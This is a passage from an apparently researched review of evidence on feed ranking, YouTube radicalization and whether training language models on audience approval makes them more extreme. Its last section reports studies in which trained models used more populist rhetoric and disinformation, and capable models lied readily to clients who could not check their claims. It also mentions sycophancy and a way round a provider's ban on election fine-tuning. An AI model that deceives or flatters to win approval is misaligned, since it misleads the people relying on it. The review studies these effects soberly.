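Politics also made up a larger share of the X feeds, at about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected, compared with about 7 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. Both platforms have changed since these experiments, and Tucker and Allen (2025) warn in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that such changes may invalidate earlier findings.

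Treatment length does not explain much by itself. The shortest treatment had one of the clearest effects, while three months on a chronological feed had none. But even six months is short compared with the years many people have spent on these platforms.

### What happens when everyone's feed changes

All of these experiments randomised individuals, who remained connected to people with ordinary feeds. Suppose a ranking adds ten hostile posts a day to a woman's feed, six that it selects for her and four that her friends share after it shows them the posts. An experiment that switches only her feed to chronological order would remove the first six, but switching everyone's feed would remove all ten. The experiment therefore underestimates the effect of the ranking.

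Effects that pass between people can be larger than direct ones. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook showed users a message that let them announce they had voted and see how many others had. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends.

Like the Bluesky experiment, these studies do not measure how people would change what they write if a platform changed the ranking for everyone. For example, a politician whose insults no longer spread might stop writing them. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarization more if platforms adopt them, partly for this reason and partly because the extension could not alter feeds on phones.

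Researchers could measure such effects by randomising whole communities of connected users. Social media companies already do this to test their own products, but academics can rarely arrange it, and a simulation costs less. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. When everyone was given a chronological feed in the simulation, the audiences of different politicians and outlets overlapped more in every month. The model tracked actual changes in this overlap only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61, and it doesn't cover what people believe, only who retweets whom.

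Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that experiments on individuals probably underestimate the effects of social media on society, which is a good reason not to treat the null results from Facebook as proof that ranking is harmless. The true effect could still be small, because interactions between people can also dampen an effect, for example if hostile posts provoke a backlash. Americans' dislike of the other party has been growing for about four decades, so ranked feeds cannot have started the rise, though they may have added to it.

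## Do recommendation systems lead people to radical material?

YouTube's recommendations rarely lead people from ordinary videos to radical ones, at least since the company changed its system in 2019. But people who already watch radical videos get many recommendations for more of them. Most of the research concerns YouTube, which says its recommender system, the software that picks which videos to offer next, accounts for 70 per cent of viewing time.

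Many people fear that recommendation systems lead viewers down a "rabbit hole" of ever more extreme videos. For this to happen, the system must offer a viewer videos more extreme than those she has been watching, she must watch them, and they must change her views. Suppose the system offers radical videos to 100 of 1,000 viewers, ten watch, and one comes to agree. The videos have radicalised that viewer, but if she would have found them through a friend, the recommendations made no difference to her views.

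In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish filter bubbles, where recommendations favour the viewer's own side without becoming more extreme, from rabbit holes, where they become more extreme. A conservative who gets one mainstream conservative video after another is in a filter bubble, and would be in a rabbit hole only if the videos moved towards something like white nationalism.

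### Where the claim came from

In a 2018 New York Times article, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She described recommendations that led from videos of Donald Trump's rallies to white supremacist rants, and from videos about jogging to videos about ultramarathons. The Wall Street Journal reported the same year that YouTube often recommended more extreme versions of the political videos people chose. In 2019 the New York Times profiled Caleb Cain, who blamed YouTube for drawing him into far-right politics. Such cases show that radicalization may happen, but they don't measure how often.

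Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, looked for the same movement in 72 million comments on videos from 349 channels. Some of the channels belonged to media organisations. The rest belonged to three communities:

- The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcast hosts who discuss contentious subjects such as race and IQ.
- The Alt-lite denies being white supremacist but flirts with white supremacist ideas.
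- The Alt-right openly supports ideas such as a state for white people only.

The researchers tracked people who had commented only on the two milder communities' videos to see whether they later commented on Alt-right ones. Among people from the 2017 group whom they could still track in 2018, about 12 per cent did, compared with less than 5 per cent of people who had commented only on media channels. These were more than 60,000 people, from an original group of 1.25 million, and most of them commented on only one or two Alt-right videos. About 40 per cent of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had previously commented only on the milder communities' videos.

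This is good evidence that many people moved from milder channels to the Alt-right, but it does not show why. A viewer might have followed a recommendation, searched for the videos or clicked a link on another site. Part of the pattern arises because Alt-right channels published most of their videos from 2016 onwards, so their audience had to come from people who had been watching something else. The analysis also tracked only movement towards the Alt-right, so it cannot show how many people left.

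Ribeiro and colleagues tested the recommendations separately by simulating a viewer who clicks on them at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel and following five of YouTube's channel suggestions, this viewer reached an Alt-right channel about 4 per cent of the time. With video suggestions, the figure was about 0.05 per cent. The simulated viewer had no viewing history, whereas a real person's recommendations depend heavily on what they have watched. Partly for this reason, the researchers avoided making bold claims about the algorithm.

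### Accounts that follow every recommendation

One solution is to give automated accounts a viewing history. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 accounts by having each watch 100 videos from one of five political categories, from very left to very right. Each account then followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for up to 20 videos.

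They estimated each video's politics from the people who shared it on Twitter. They counted how many well-known left-wing accounts (*L*) and right-wing accounts (*R*) those people followed, and calculated

*slant = (R − L) / (R + L)*

A video whose sharers followed 30 right-wing accounts and 10 left-wing ones would score +0.5, on a scale from −1 to +1.

The recommendations matched the accounts' politics. The top video on the homepage was very right-wing for 65.5 per cent of the very right-wing accounts, and very left-wing for 58 per cent of the very left-wing ones. But following the recommendations hardly made the videos more extreme. The average slant moved from +0.77 to +0.79 for the very right-wing accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very left-wing ones. Accounts in the three middle categories showed no such movement. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues' 2022 preprint, *YouTube, The Great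 Radicalizer*, had called the recommendations in this audit "increasingly radical", but the published article found no meaningful increase in extremity.

The audit did find that recommendations for channels earlier researchers had listed as problematic rose from 1.2 per cent of all recommendations at the first step to 2.5 per cent at the tenth, then declined. About 36 per cent of the accounts got at least one. Even rare recommendations reach many viewers over a long session. If each of 20 videos has a 2 per cent chance of coming from such a channel, about a third of viewers will see at least one. But the 36 per cent figure overstates how many accounts got radical material, because the list included socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web as well as white nationalists and believers in the QAnon conspiracy theory.

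Unlike real people, these accounts followed every recommendation. Ribeiro raises this objection in *New Study Suggests Right-Wing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm* (Iyer, 2023) and adds that the accounts' viewing histories were artificial. The method helps show what YouTube recommends, but it cannot show what people watch.

### What real viewers watched

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, 2023) used a browser extension to log the videos that 1,181 consenting Americans watched in the second half of 2020 and the recommendations shown beside those videos. They used existing lists to classify channels as mainstream media, "alternative" (a category milder than extremist that overlaps with "anti-woke" commentary), extremist or other.

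Only 6 per cent of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 15 per cent watched any from an alternative one. About 0.6 per cent of participants, equivalent to seven people, accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels. Because there were so few heavy viewers, the exact share is very uncertain.

Most people who watched extremist videos had sought out such material. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85 per cent of the views of these videos. Nearly half of all views of these videos came from links outside YouTube, including links on loosely moderated social media sites such as Gab and 4chan. The viewers had also tended to express hostility towards women in a survey two years earlier. The researchers' model predicts that a person with the lowest score for hostile sexism would watch five seconds of extremist videos a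 week, and a person with the highest score 51 minutes.

Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes, using four conditions that each narrowed the definition further.

| Condition added at each step | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
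| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1 per cent of participants met all four conditions and ended up at an extremist channel. But the conditions about subscriptions are strict. If someone subscribes to an extremist channel after a recommendation introduces them to it, only their first visit counts as a rabbit hole, although the recommendation may have led to the later visits too. If they subscribed before the study began, none of their visits counts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound.

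The recommendations did much more to keep people watching extremist videos than to introduce new viewers to them. Extremist videos made up 41 per cent of the recommendations beside other videos from extremist channels. Such recommendations were very rare beside mainstream news and non-political videos.

### A comparison with the same viewer's own choices

Viewing histories cannot show what people would have watched if they had let YouTube choose. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* by giving several automated accounts the same real person's history.

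Four bots began by watching the same 60 videos that the person had watched, in the same order. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three stopped copying her. One always took the top "up next" recommendation, one picked at random from the sidebar beside the video, and one picked at random from the homepage. The researchers then calculated

*effect of the user's choices = partisanship of her own videos − partisanship of the recommended videos*

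Suppose a conservative woman chose videos that average 0.20 on a scale where 0 is neutral and higher numbers are further right. If the videos watched by the bot that follows recommendations average 0.08, her own choices took her 0.12 further right than the recommendations would have.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran this experiment with the histories of 125 people, 93 of whom had watched a substantial amount of far-right news. For centrists, the recommendations made little difference. For far-right viewers, bots that followed the recommendations ended up with more moderate videos than the viewers had chosen, and the gap was largest for the heaviest viewers. Another experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

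This can be true even though the trained accounts got recommendations that matched their politics. A far-right viewer's recommendations can lean well to the right and still be more moderate than what she would pick herself.

The researchers also tested how quickly recommendations change when a far-right viewer loses interest in such material. After a bot with a far-right history switched to a centrist's videos, far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90.

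Counterfactual bots give the best evidence so far on the effect of YouTube's recommendations, but they do not show what people would watch without recommendations. A real person's viewing history, like a chronological feed, already reflects what the platform showed her earlier. A bot that picks at random also behaves differently from someone looking for extreme videos. If two of the 20 videos in a sidebar are more extreme than the last one watched and the rest are milder, a random choice will usually lead to a milder video, but a viewer who always picks one of the two can use the recommendations to find more and more extreme material.

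*Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) also found that users were in mild ideological echo chambers, mainly because of what they chose to watch rather than because of the algorithm. Liu and colleagues, describing an earlier version of the study, say that participants logged in to their own accounts and followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation, for more than 20 videos. The recommendations could therefore reflect participants' real histories, but participants did not choose which ones to follow.

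The researchers found what they call rabbit holes, meaning recommendations that resemble the current video but are no more extreme. The longer people followed the recommendations, the narrower the range of politics they saw. People of all political views moved towards moderately conservative videos, which for very conservative viewers meant moving towards the centre.

### Whether the videos change people's views

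Even if a system recommends extreme videos, they might not persuade the people who watch them. Liu and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 8,883 Americans between 2021 and 2024. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and varied the recommendations.

In the first three experiments, participants watched a starting video and then chose up to four more, each from four recommendations shown after the previous video. Some participants saw balanced recommendations, with two from each side of the issue, while others saw slanted ones, with three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. The average session lasted 23 minutes. Participants answered policy questions before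 and after watching, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched but had little effect on their opinions. The two exceptions were both in the third experiment, which covered the minimum wage. Conservatives who got slanted recommendations ended up 0.03 more conservative than those who got balanced ones, a shift equivalent to 12 per cent of people moving one step to the right on every five-point question. Moderates who had started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 more conservative. Neither effect appeared in the second experiment, which covered the same issue but recruited participants through a different service.

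The results may have been weak partly because the two sets of recommendations led to similar viewing. The slanted recommendations raised the share of videos that people chose from their own side by 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives. Over four choices, that is about a quarter to a half of one extra video. Such a small change in viewing would probably have a small effect on opinions even if the videos were persuasive.

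The fourth experiment avoided this problem by showing its 1,032 participants a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage instead of letting them choose. The series either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on anyone's opinions. Moderates' views did depend modestly on whether they had watched liberal or conservative videos, so the experiment could detect some persuasion.

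These results count against the idea that a session of increasingly extreme videos quickly radicalises ordinary viewers, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of years of viewing. The researchers also avoided subjects such as white nationalism for ethical reasons, so they tested videos from the ends of an ordinary policy debate instead of the material that worried Tufekci. Liu and colleagues mention a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

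Liu and colleagues liken their fixed series to YouTube's autoplay and to YouTube Shorts, its feed of short videos. On Shorts or TikTok, the viewer keeps watching unless she swipes away, so a feed could take her to radical material with less effort on her part than if she had to pick each video from a list. One session about the minimum wage, with no personalisation, is weak evidence about a feed that adapts to someone every day. Both Chen and colleagues and Hosseinmardi and colleagues also used viewing histories from desktop computers, which left out phones.

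### Supply and demand

*Right-Wing YouTube* (Munger and Phillips, 2022) offers an explanation other than recommendations for the far right's audience on YouTube. It argues that researchers should look at who makes far-right videos and who wants them. YouTube made it cheap to start a channel and easy to find an audience for views that television did not cater to. Munger and Phillips think the main danger is that creators build communities of committed viewers, who then develop radical ideas together.

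Their strongest evidence is that viewing of far-right videos peaked in 2017 and had been falling for well over a year when YouTube changed its algorithm in January 2019 to demote such videos. Most of the growth in right-wing videos and viewing over the following two years came from mainstream conservatives who had joined the platform. An algorithm that steadily pushed viewers towards the extremes should have produced the opposite pattern. But total views do not show what happened to individuals, and recommendations could still have helped the far right grow before 2017.

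Creators also respond to their audiences, much as Twitter users seem to post more outrage when it earns them likes. In a later version of the argument, *The YouTube Apparatus*, Munger (2024) says that audiences and creators radicalise each other. Suppose a fitness coach makes nine exercise videos that get 1,000 views each and one about immigration that gets 5,000. She has a reason to make more videos about immigration, even if YouTube recommends all ten equally. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a real channel, The Golden One, which began mostly with workouts and video games and became more political as it grew into one of the most popular Alt-right channels.

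None of the experiments on recommendations could detect this process, because they all used existing videos. Competition for attention could make the available videos more extreme even if the recommendations treated every side alike. Munger's descriptive evidence shows that patterns of audience response differ between independent creators and channels run by media organisations, but it doesn't show that audience feedback made any particular creator more extreme.

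### What the reassuring results could miss

Critics of YouTube can reply that researchers studied its recommendations too late. The company says its 2019 changes halved the time people spent watching "borderline" videos and harmful misinformation through recommendations. Even Ribeiro and colleagues collected their recommendations that summer, after the first changes. No one outside the company can recreate the older system, so the journalists of 2018 may have described it accurately. Liu and colleagues partly answer this objection by testing recommendations more slanted than YouTube's current ones, but only for 23 minutes.

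An earlier paper, *Systematic review*, concluded that YouTube's recommender "can facilitate pathways to problematic content". This is compatible with the later findings, because such pathways can exist even if few people follow them.

Rare events can also matter on a platform this large. Hosseinmardi and colleagues put YouTube's active users in the United States at more than 250 million. If 1 per cent of them followed a recommendation to an unfamiliar extremist channel, as in the study by Chen and colleagues, that would be 2.5 million people in less than half a year. Most would probably watch a video or two and move on, but the small fraction who didn't would still be a lot of people.

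A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few vulnerable people. Suppose a slanted feed moves 1 per cent of viewers by half the length of the opinion scale and leaves everyone else unchanged. The average would move by only 0.005 of the scale's length, and the first three experiments by Liu and colleagues could reliably detect only effects of 0.02 to 0.04 or larger. The researchers looked for larger effects by age, education, political interest and YouTube use and found none, but vulnerable people might not differ from others in those ways. Studies using counterfactual bots partly address this problem because they focus on heavy viewers of far-right videos, but they provide less evidence about people who have not yet become heavy viewers.

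### Which links hold

YouTube recommends more of what people already watch, including radical videos to those who watch them. The evidence that it recommends increasingly extreme videos is weak. The largest audit found only a tiny increase in extremity, and in the study with counterfactual bots, recommendations were more moderate than far-right viewers' own choices. Real viewers sometimes follow recommendations to radical material, but most who do already subscribe to similar channels. Short experiments found little or no effect on people's views, and no study here measured the effect of years of viewing.

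The rabbit hole therefore poorly describes what YouTube has done to most of its users since 2019, though it may describe what happened to some people, especially before then. A recommender can also help radical creators without converting anyone. If it reliably brings them viewers who already agree, they have a reason to keep making radical videos.

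## Does training language models to win an audience make them more extreme?

Training a language model to win an audience's approval can make its rhetoric slightly more populist and its claims less accurate. Experiments so far have not measured whether it also moves the model's policy positions away from the middle of public opinion.

### How a model differs from a candidate and from a feed

Several explanations for extremity among politicians do not apply to language models, which have no careers, donors or party nominations. Moderates may decline to run for Congress, donors penalise extremists less than general-election voters do, and primary voters can punish a candidate who moves towards the centre. None of this affects a model unless its developer recreates it, for example by asking only one party's supporters for their approval.

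A model can also change its message freely, because it has no voting record to contradict the new one. The finding by Lee and colleagues that House members hardly adjust their positions is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave. A model is closer to the parties in Downs's theory than any real politician is, so the theory's predicted pull towards the median voter is more relevant to it. However, a model that writes for a human candidate has to work with that candidate's record.

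A feed can only choose among posts that people have already written. If angry posts get more attention, the feed shows more of them, and authors may slowly learn to write more. A model that learns that angry posts get attention writes them itself. Evidence about which messages people react to is therefore more useful for predicting a model's behaviour than evidence about which accounts a platform amplified.

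Developers usually limit how far training can move a model. A common method subtracts a penalty for departing from the starting model, so that training maximises

*reward − β × distance from the starting model*

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. With the usual measure of distance, the best response is to multiply the starting probability of each message by *e*^(reward/β) and rescale the results to add up to 1.

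Suppose a model initially writes hostile messages 10 per cent of the time and measured ones the rest of the time, and each hostile message earns one more unit of reward than a measured one. Training raises the hostile share to 23 per cent if β is 1, 45 per cent if β is 0.5, and 86 per cent if β is 0.25. The same audience can therefore produce a small or a large change, depending on the value of β the developer chooses.

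### Reward signals as voting rules

The developer also decides how to measure approval. They can keep the message that most people prefer, as in an election, or the one with the most likes, replies and shares in total, as in an engagement-ranked feed. With the second measure, a hostile post can beat a centrist one by 12 reactions to 6 even though most people would rather see the centrist one.

Many developers instead collect choices between pairs of messages from many people, pool them, and fit a reward model, a program that predicts a score for any message. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard way of fitting this model ranks messages by a voting rule called the Borda count. A message's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another message, averaged over all the other messages. The proof assumes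 unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs.

These rules can produce three different winners from the same audience. Suppose 51 people want to cut a bus subsidy by a tenth and 49 want to cut it by two-thirds, and everyone prefers proposals closer to their own view. A model drafts three messages, and the one about abolishing the subsidy attracts many angry replies.

| Draft | Majority votes | Borda count | Reactions (assumed) |
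|---|---|---|---|
| Cut by a tenth | Beats both others, 51 to 49 | 51% | 5 |
| Cut by two-thirds | Loses to a tenth, beats abolition 100 to 0 | 74.5% | 10 |
| Abolish | Loses to both others | 24.5% | 30 |

The majority rule picks the median voter's position, the Borda count picks the two-thirds cut, and the count of reactions picks abolition.

The Borda winner depends on which other drafts are in the pool. The two-thirds cut wins here because everyone prefers it to abolition. If the third draft proposed doubling the subsidy instead, the cut of a tenth would win by 75.5 to 74.5. A model that writes many extreme drafts on one side can therefore help a fairly extreme one win.

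Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that people can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 51 people who want the smaller cut claimed to prefer abolition to the two-thirds cut, the two-thirds cut's Borda count would fall to 49 per cent and the smaller cut would win.

Pooling people's choices also hides how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. Training on all users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which is a small benefit to most users and a serious loss to the students who need the money. Counting reactions would give more weight to people with strong feelings, but also to angry people. Training on individual users' ratings also risks teaching the chatbot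 to flatter them, a problem that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses.

### Moloch's Bargain

Moloch's Bargain is the best-known experiment on training models to compete for approval, and it used the majority rule. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which each have about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The prompts told the models to stay faithful to the source.

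GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated the 20 people who chose between each pair of messages. In the simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, the model being trained learned to imitate the message that the majority chose. Text feedback, the other method, also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of both messages, so that it could learn why one had won.

Training usually made the models' messages more likely to win. After training with text feedback, Llama's campaign statements won 54.9 per cent of contests against the untrained model's, and Qwen's won 53.0 per cent. El and Zou then had a larger model, GPT-4o, check every test message for undesirable content.

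| Percentage of messages with | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populist rhetoric (elections) | Qwen | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
| | Llama | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| | Llama | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| | Llama | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
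| | Llama | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts (social media) | Qwen | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| | Llama | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Every rate rose except Llama's rate of social media disinformation. But the most quoted figures are relative increases, which sound larger than the absolute changes. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose 188.6 per cent, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Qwen's populist rhetoric rose 12.5 per cent, from about 273 statements to about 307.

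The abstract also combines results from different models. It pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with the 12.5 per cent rise in populist rhetoric, but the 4.9-point gain was Llama's, and Llama's populist rhetoric rose 8.5 per cent. The 12.5 per cent rise was Qwen's, and Qwen gained only 2.4 points in vote share with that training method.

### How much of the change is real

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist rhetoric rose again, by 14 to 25 per cent, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The effect on populist rhetoric is therefore more reliable than the effect on disinformation.

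The repeat also shows how much the rates vary without training. Untrained Llama used populist rhetoric in 23.0 per cent of statements in the first experiment and 20.9 per cent in the second. The untrained models had no contact with either audience, so this difference should come only from chance or a different choice of test items. It is larger than the effect of training on Llama in the first experiment.

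Llama's apparent improvement on social media may also be partly due to chance. Its disinformation rate before training was 7.8 per cent in one experiment and 5.9 per cent in the other, but its rate after text feedback was about the same in both (5.5 and 5.7 per cent).

Even so, populist rhetoric rose in all eight comparisons across two models, two methods and two audiences. All four trained versions of Llama also exceeded the higher of its two untrained rates. The most likely explanation is a small real increase. It is less clear that the audience's preferences caused it. Training a model on its own writing might change its style whichever messages the audience prefers, and the study did not include a model trained on randomly chosen messages to test this.

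Populist rhetoric also explains little of the trained models' success. After training with text feedback, Llama used it in about 2 more of every 100 statements. Even if those statements had won all their contests instead of half, Llama's win rate would have risen by only about 1 percentage point, but it rose by 4.9. El and Zou report that success and bad behaviour usually rose together, but each correlation is based on only three data points, one for an untrained model and two for its trained versions.

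More training could have larger effects. El and Zou trained each model in one round, with only two drafts per item. If 26.7 per cent of drafts are populist and a populist draft always beats a non-populist one, about 46 per cent of the winners will be populist. Qwen reached 30.0 per cent, so either the simulated voters only mildly preferred populism or the model learned only part of their preference. A company could run many rounds. If every round raised the odds of populist rhetoric by as much as the first, ten rounds would take Qwen to about 65 per cent. Nobody has shown that the effect would continue at this rate, and an audience might tire of the rhetoric long before then.

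### Populist phrases and simulated voters

A statement counted as populist if it used charged language such as "take back" or "fight for the people". A candidate can use such language while proposing a tax cut of any size. In one of El and Zou's examples, the untrained model's text described a candidate as a defender of the Constitution, while the trained versions' text described the "radical progressive left" as attacking the Constitution. The trained versions' statements are clearly more hostile, but they don't propose a different policy.

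The check for disinformation was narrow too. A message counted as disinformation only if it contained numbers that were not in the source, so a correct statistic from elsewhere would count, while an invented endorsement would not.

The simulated audience was also unlike a real electorate. Its members had short biographies, and the published examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. The second audience had no stated political views. So even if El and Zou had scored policy positions, they could not have measured how far a candidate was from the median voter.

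AI judges may also have their own preference for polarized content. *Polarization by Default* (2026) tested how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose posts from Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit. Models from all three companies almost always favoured more polarized posts. The preference was stronger when the prompt gave no guidance than when it asked for engaging or informative posts. If GPT-4o mini has a similar preference, a model trained to win over the simulated voters could learn polarizing language that real voters would not reward.

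However, AI audiences do not always reward hostility. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a social network whose users are all AI agents. Among agents that wrote toxic posts, 80 per cent got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the other 20 per cent got far more on their toxic ones.

El and Zou tested only the sales task with people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one written by the untrained Llama and one by Llama after text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation.

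This is good evidence that a simulated audience can teach a model to please real customers, but it doesn't show that customers reward deception. Only 2.6 per cent of the trained model's pitches contained misrepresentation, so probably only about one of the 49 did. People must have preferred most of the others for different reasons. El and Zou also acknowledge that real voters may know enough to punish a false claim.

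The researchers also tried the training on GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's service accepted the sales and social media tasks but rejected the election task because it blocks training on election content. A campaign could avoid this restriction by training an open model.

### Stronger models in competition

Later studies of competition among more capable models have mostly tested for lying rather than political extremity. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private description of its real abilities, and GPT-4o played a client who could not check the bidders' claims. After a session, a bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its strategy, but the model itself did not change.

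From the start, between 84 and 94 per cent of the models' single-turn bids contained at least one falsehood when the instructions did not mention deception. In the version that allowed deception, the Qwen model's win rate rose from 12 to 56 per cent after it revised its strategy, and it also lied more.

But more lying did not always win many more contracts. Permission to deceive raised the share of GPT-5's statements containing a falsehood from 64 to 78 per cent, while its win rate rose only from 6 to 8 per cent. The experiment suggests that capable models will readily lie to a client who cannot check, with or without further competition.

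*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that a short, 50-step run of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn more reward, changed the rate of deception by only 2 points. The rate rose when the reward favoured the business and fell when it favoured honesty, but neither change was clearly different from chance. Training the model on examples selected for honesty did reduce how often it lied. Reward-based training therefore need not make a model less honest, and the direction of any effect may depend on what the developer rewards.

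### Rewards from real people

In the largest test with a human audience, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). The researchers used some of the conversations to build a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. A chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

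With two Llama models, this method moved people's opinions by an extra 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, but the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. These results with real people support the concern that rewarding success with an audience can reduce accuracy.

The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Models persuaded people mainly by giving them many facts and apparent facts, and the most persuasive models made more mistakes as they added more claims. Prompts that asked for moral appeals worked worse than a simple instruction to be persuasive. On Twitter, by contrast, moral and emotional words get more shares.

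Imitating persuasive messages does not always make a model less truthful, which complicates the lesson of Moloch's Bargain. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, much as rejection fine-tuning imitates winning messages. The share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, and persuasiveness barely changed. Some of the conversations came from more capable models, which may explain the gain in accuracy.

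The reward model had a smaller effect on more advanced commercial models such as GPT-4.5, about 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. Similarly, an audience can't select an extreme reply if the model never drafts one.

Rewarding a model for likes might encourage more hostility than rewarding it for persuasion, because it can win likes by pleasing people who already agree but has to address people who disagree to change their minds. The researchers told each model which side to argue, so the study could not show whether positions became more extreme.

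Meta has trained a model on real clicks. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) built a reward model from click data on past advertisements that differed only in their text. They used it to train AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model that suggests wording to advertisers, with penalties for long text and for moving too far from the starting model.

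In a ten-week experiment with 34,849 American advertisers, those who had AdLlama got 6.7 per cent more clicks per view than those whose model had only learned to imitate good advertisements. Their click rate was about 3.3 per cent, compared with 3.1, and the relative increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 13 per cent. The experiment shows that companies can profit from this kind of training, but Jiang and colleagues did not report whether the new text was less truthful or more sensational. Advertisers also chose which suggestions to use, so they could reject a false claim before the public saw it.

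### Training on Reddit votes

Reddit votes are a reward closer to social media engagement. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model on about 400,000 comments from 14,000 Reddit communities to predict whether a comment would earn at least 40 per cent as much karma (roughly upvotes minus downvotes) as the comment it answered. They then used it to train two versions of each of six models, which had between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. They trained one version on ordinary chatbot conversations and the other on Reddit threads.

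| | Trained on ordinary chats | Trained on Reddit threads |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Fell in five models, almost unchanged in one | Rose in three, fell in three |
| Score on a test of common misconceptions | Fell in all six | Fell in three, rose in three |

According to the abstract, factual accuracy fell in all conditions, but on this test the three Pythia models improved after training on Reddit threads. The result for ordinary chats is more consistent and suggests that a reward based on Reddit votes can make a model less truthful even if it never sees a Reddit post in training.

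The same reward made most models less toxic, which counts against the idea that every reward from social media teaches hostility. One reason may be that a downvote on Reddit lowers a comment's score, while an angry reply on other platforms can raise a post's rank. Scott and Roberts did not test this explanation or measure political bias, and all of their models were far weaker than current ones.

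*RLNVR* (2025), which proposes a way to train models on social media engagement, warns that rewarding engagement alone may teach a model to write sensational or divisive posts. It recommends adding measures of quality to the reward. This warning is a reasonable prediction rather than a measured result.

### Policy positions

Two studies come closer to showing what happens to positions. In *LLM Economist* (2025), AI agents in a simulated economy elect one agent each year to set taxes, and each candidate publishes a tax schedule before the vote. In a run with three agents, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off than the other two. The policy served the majority who voted for it, which shows that a policy can seriously harm some people without being far from what most voters want.

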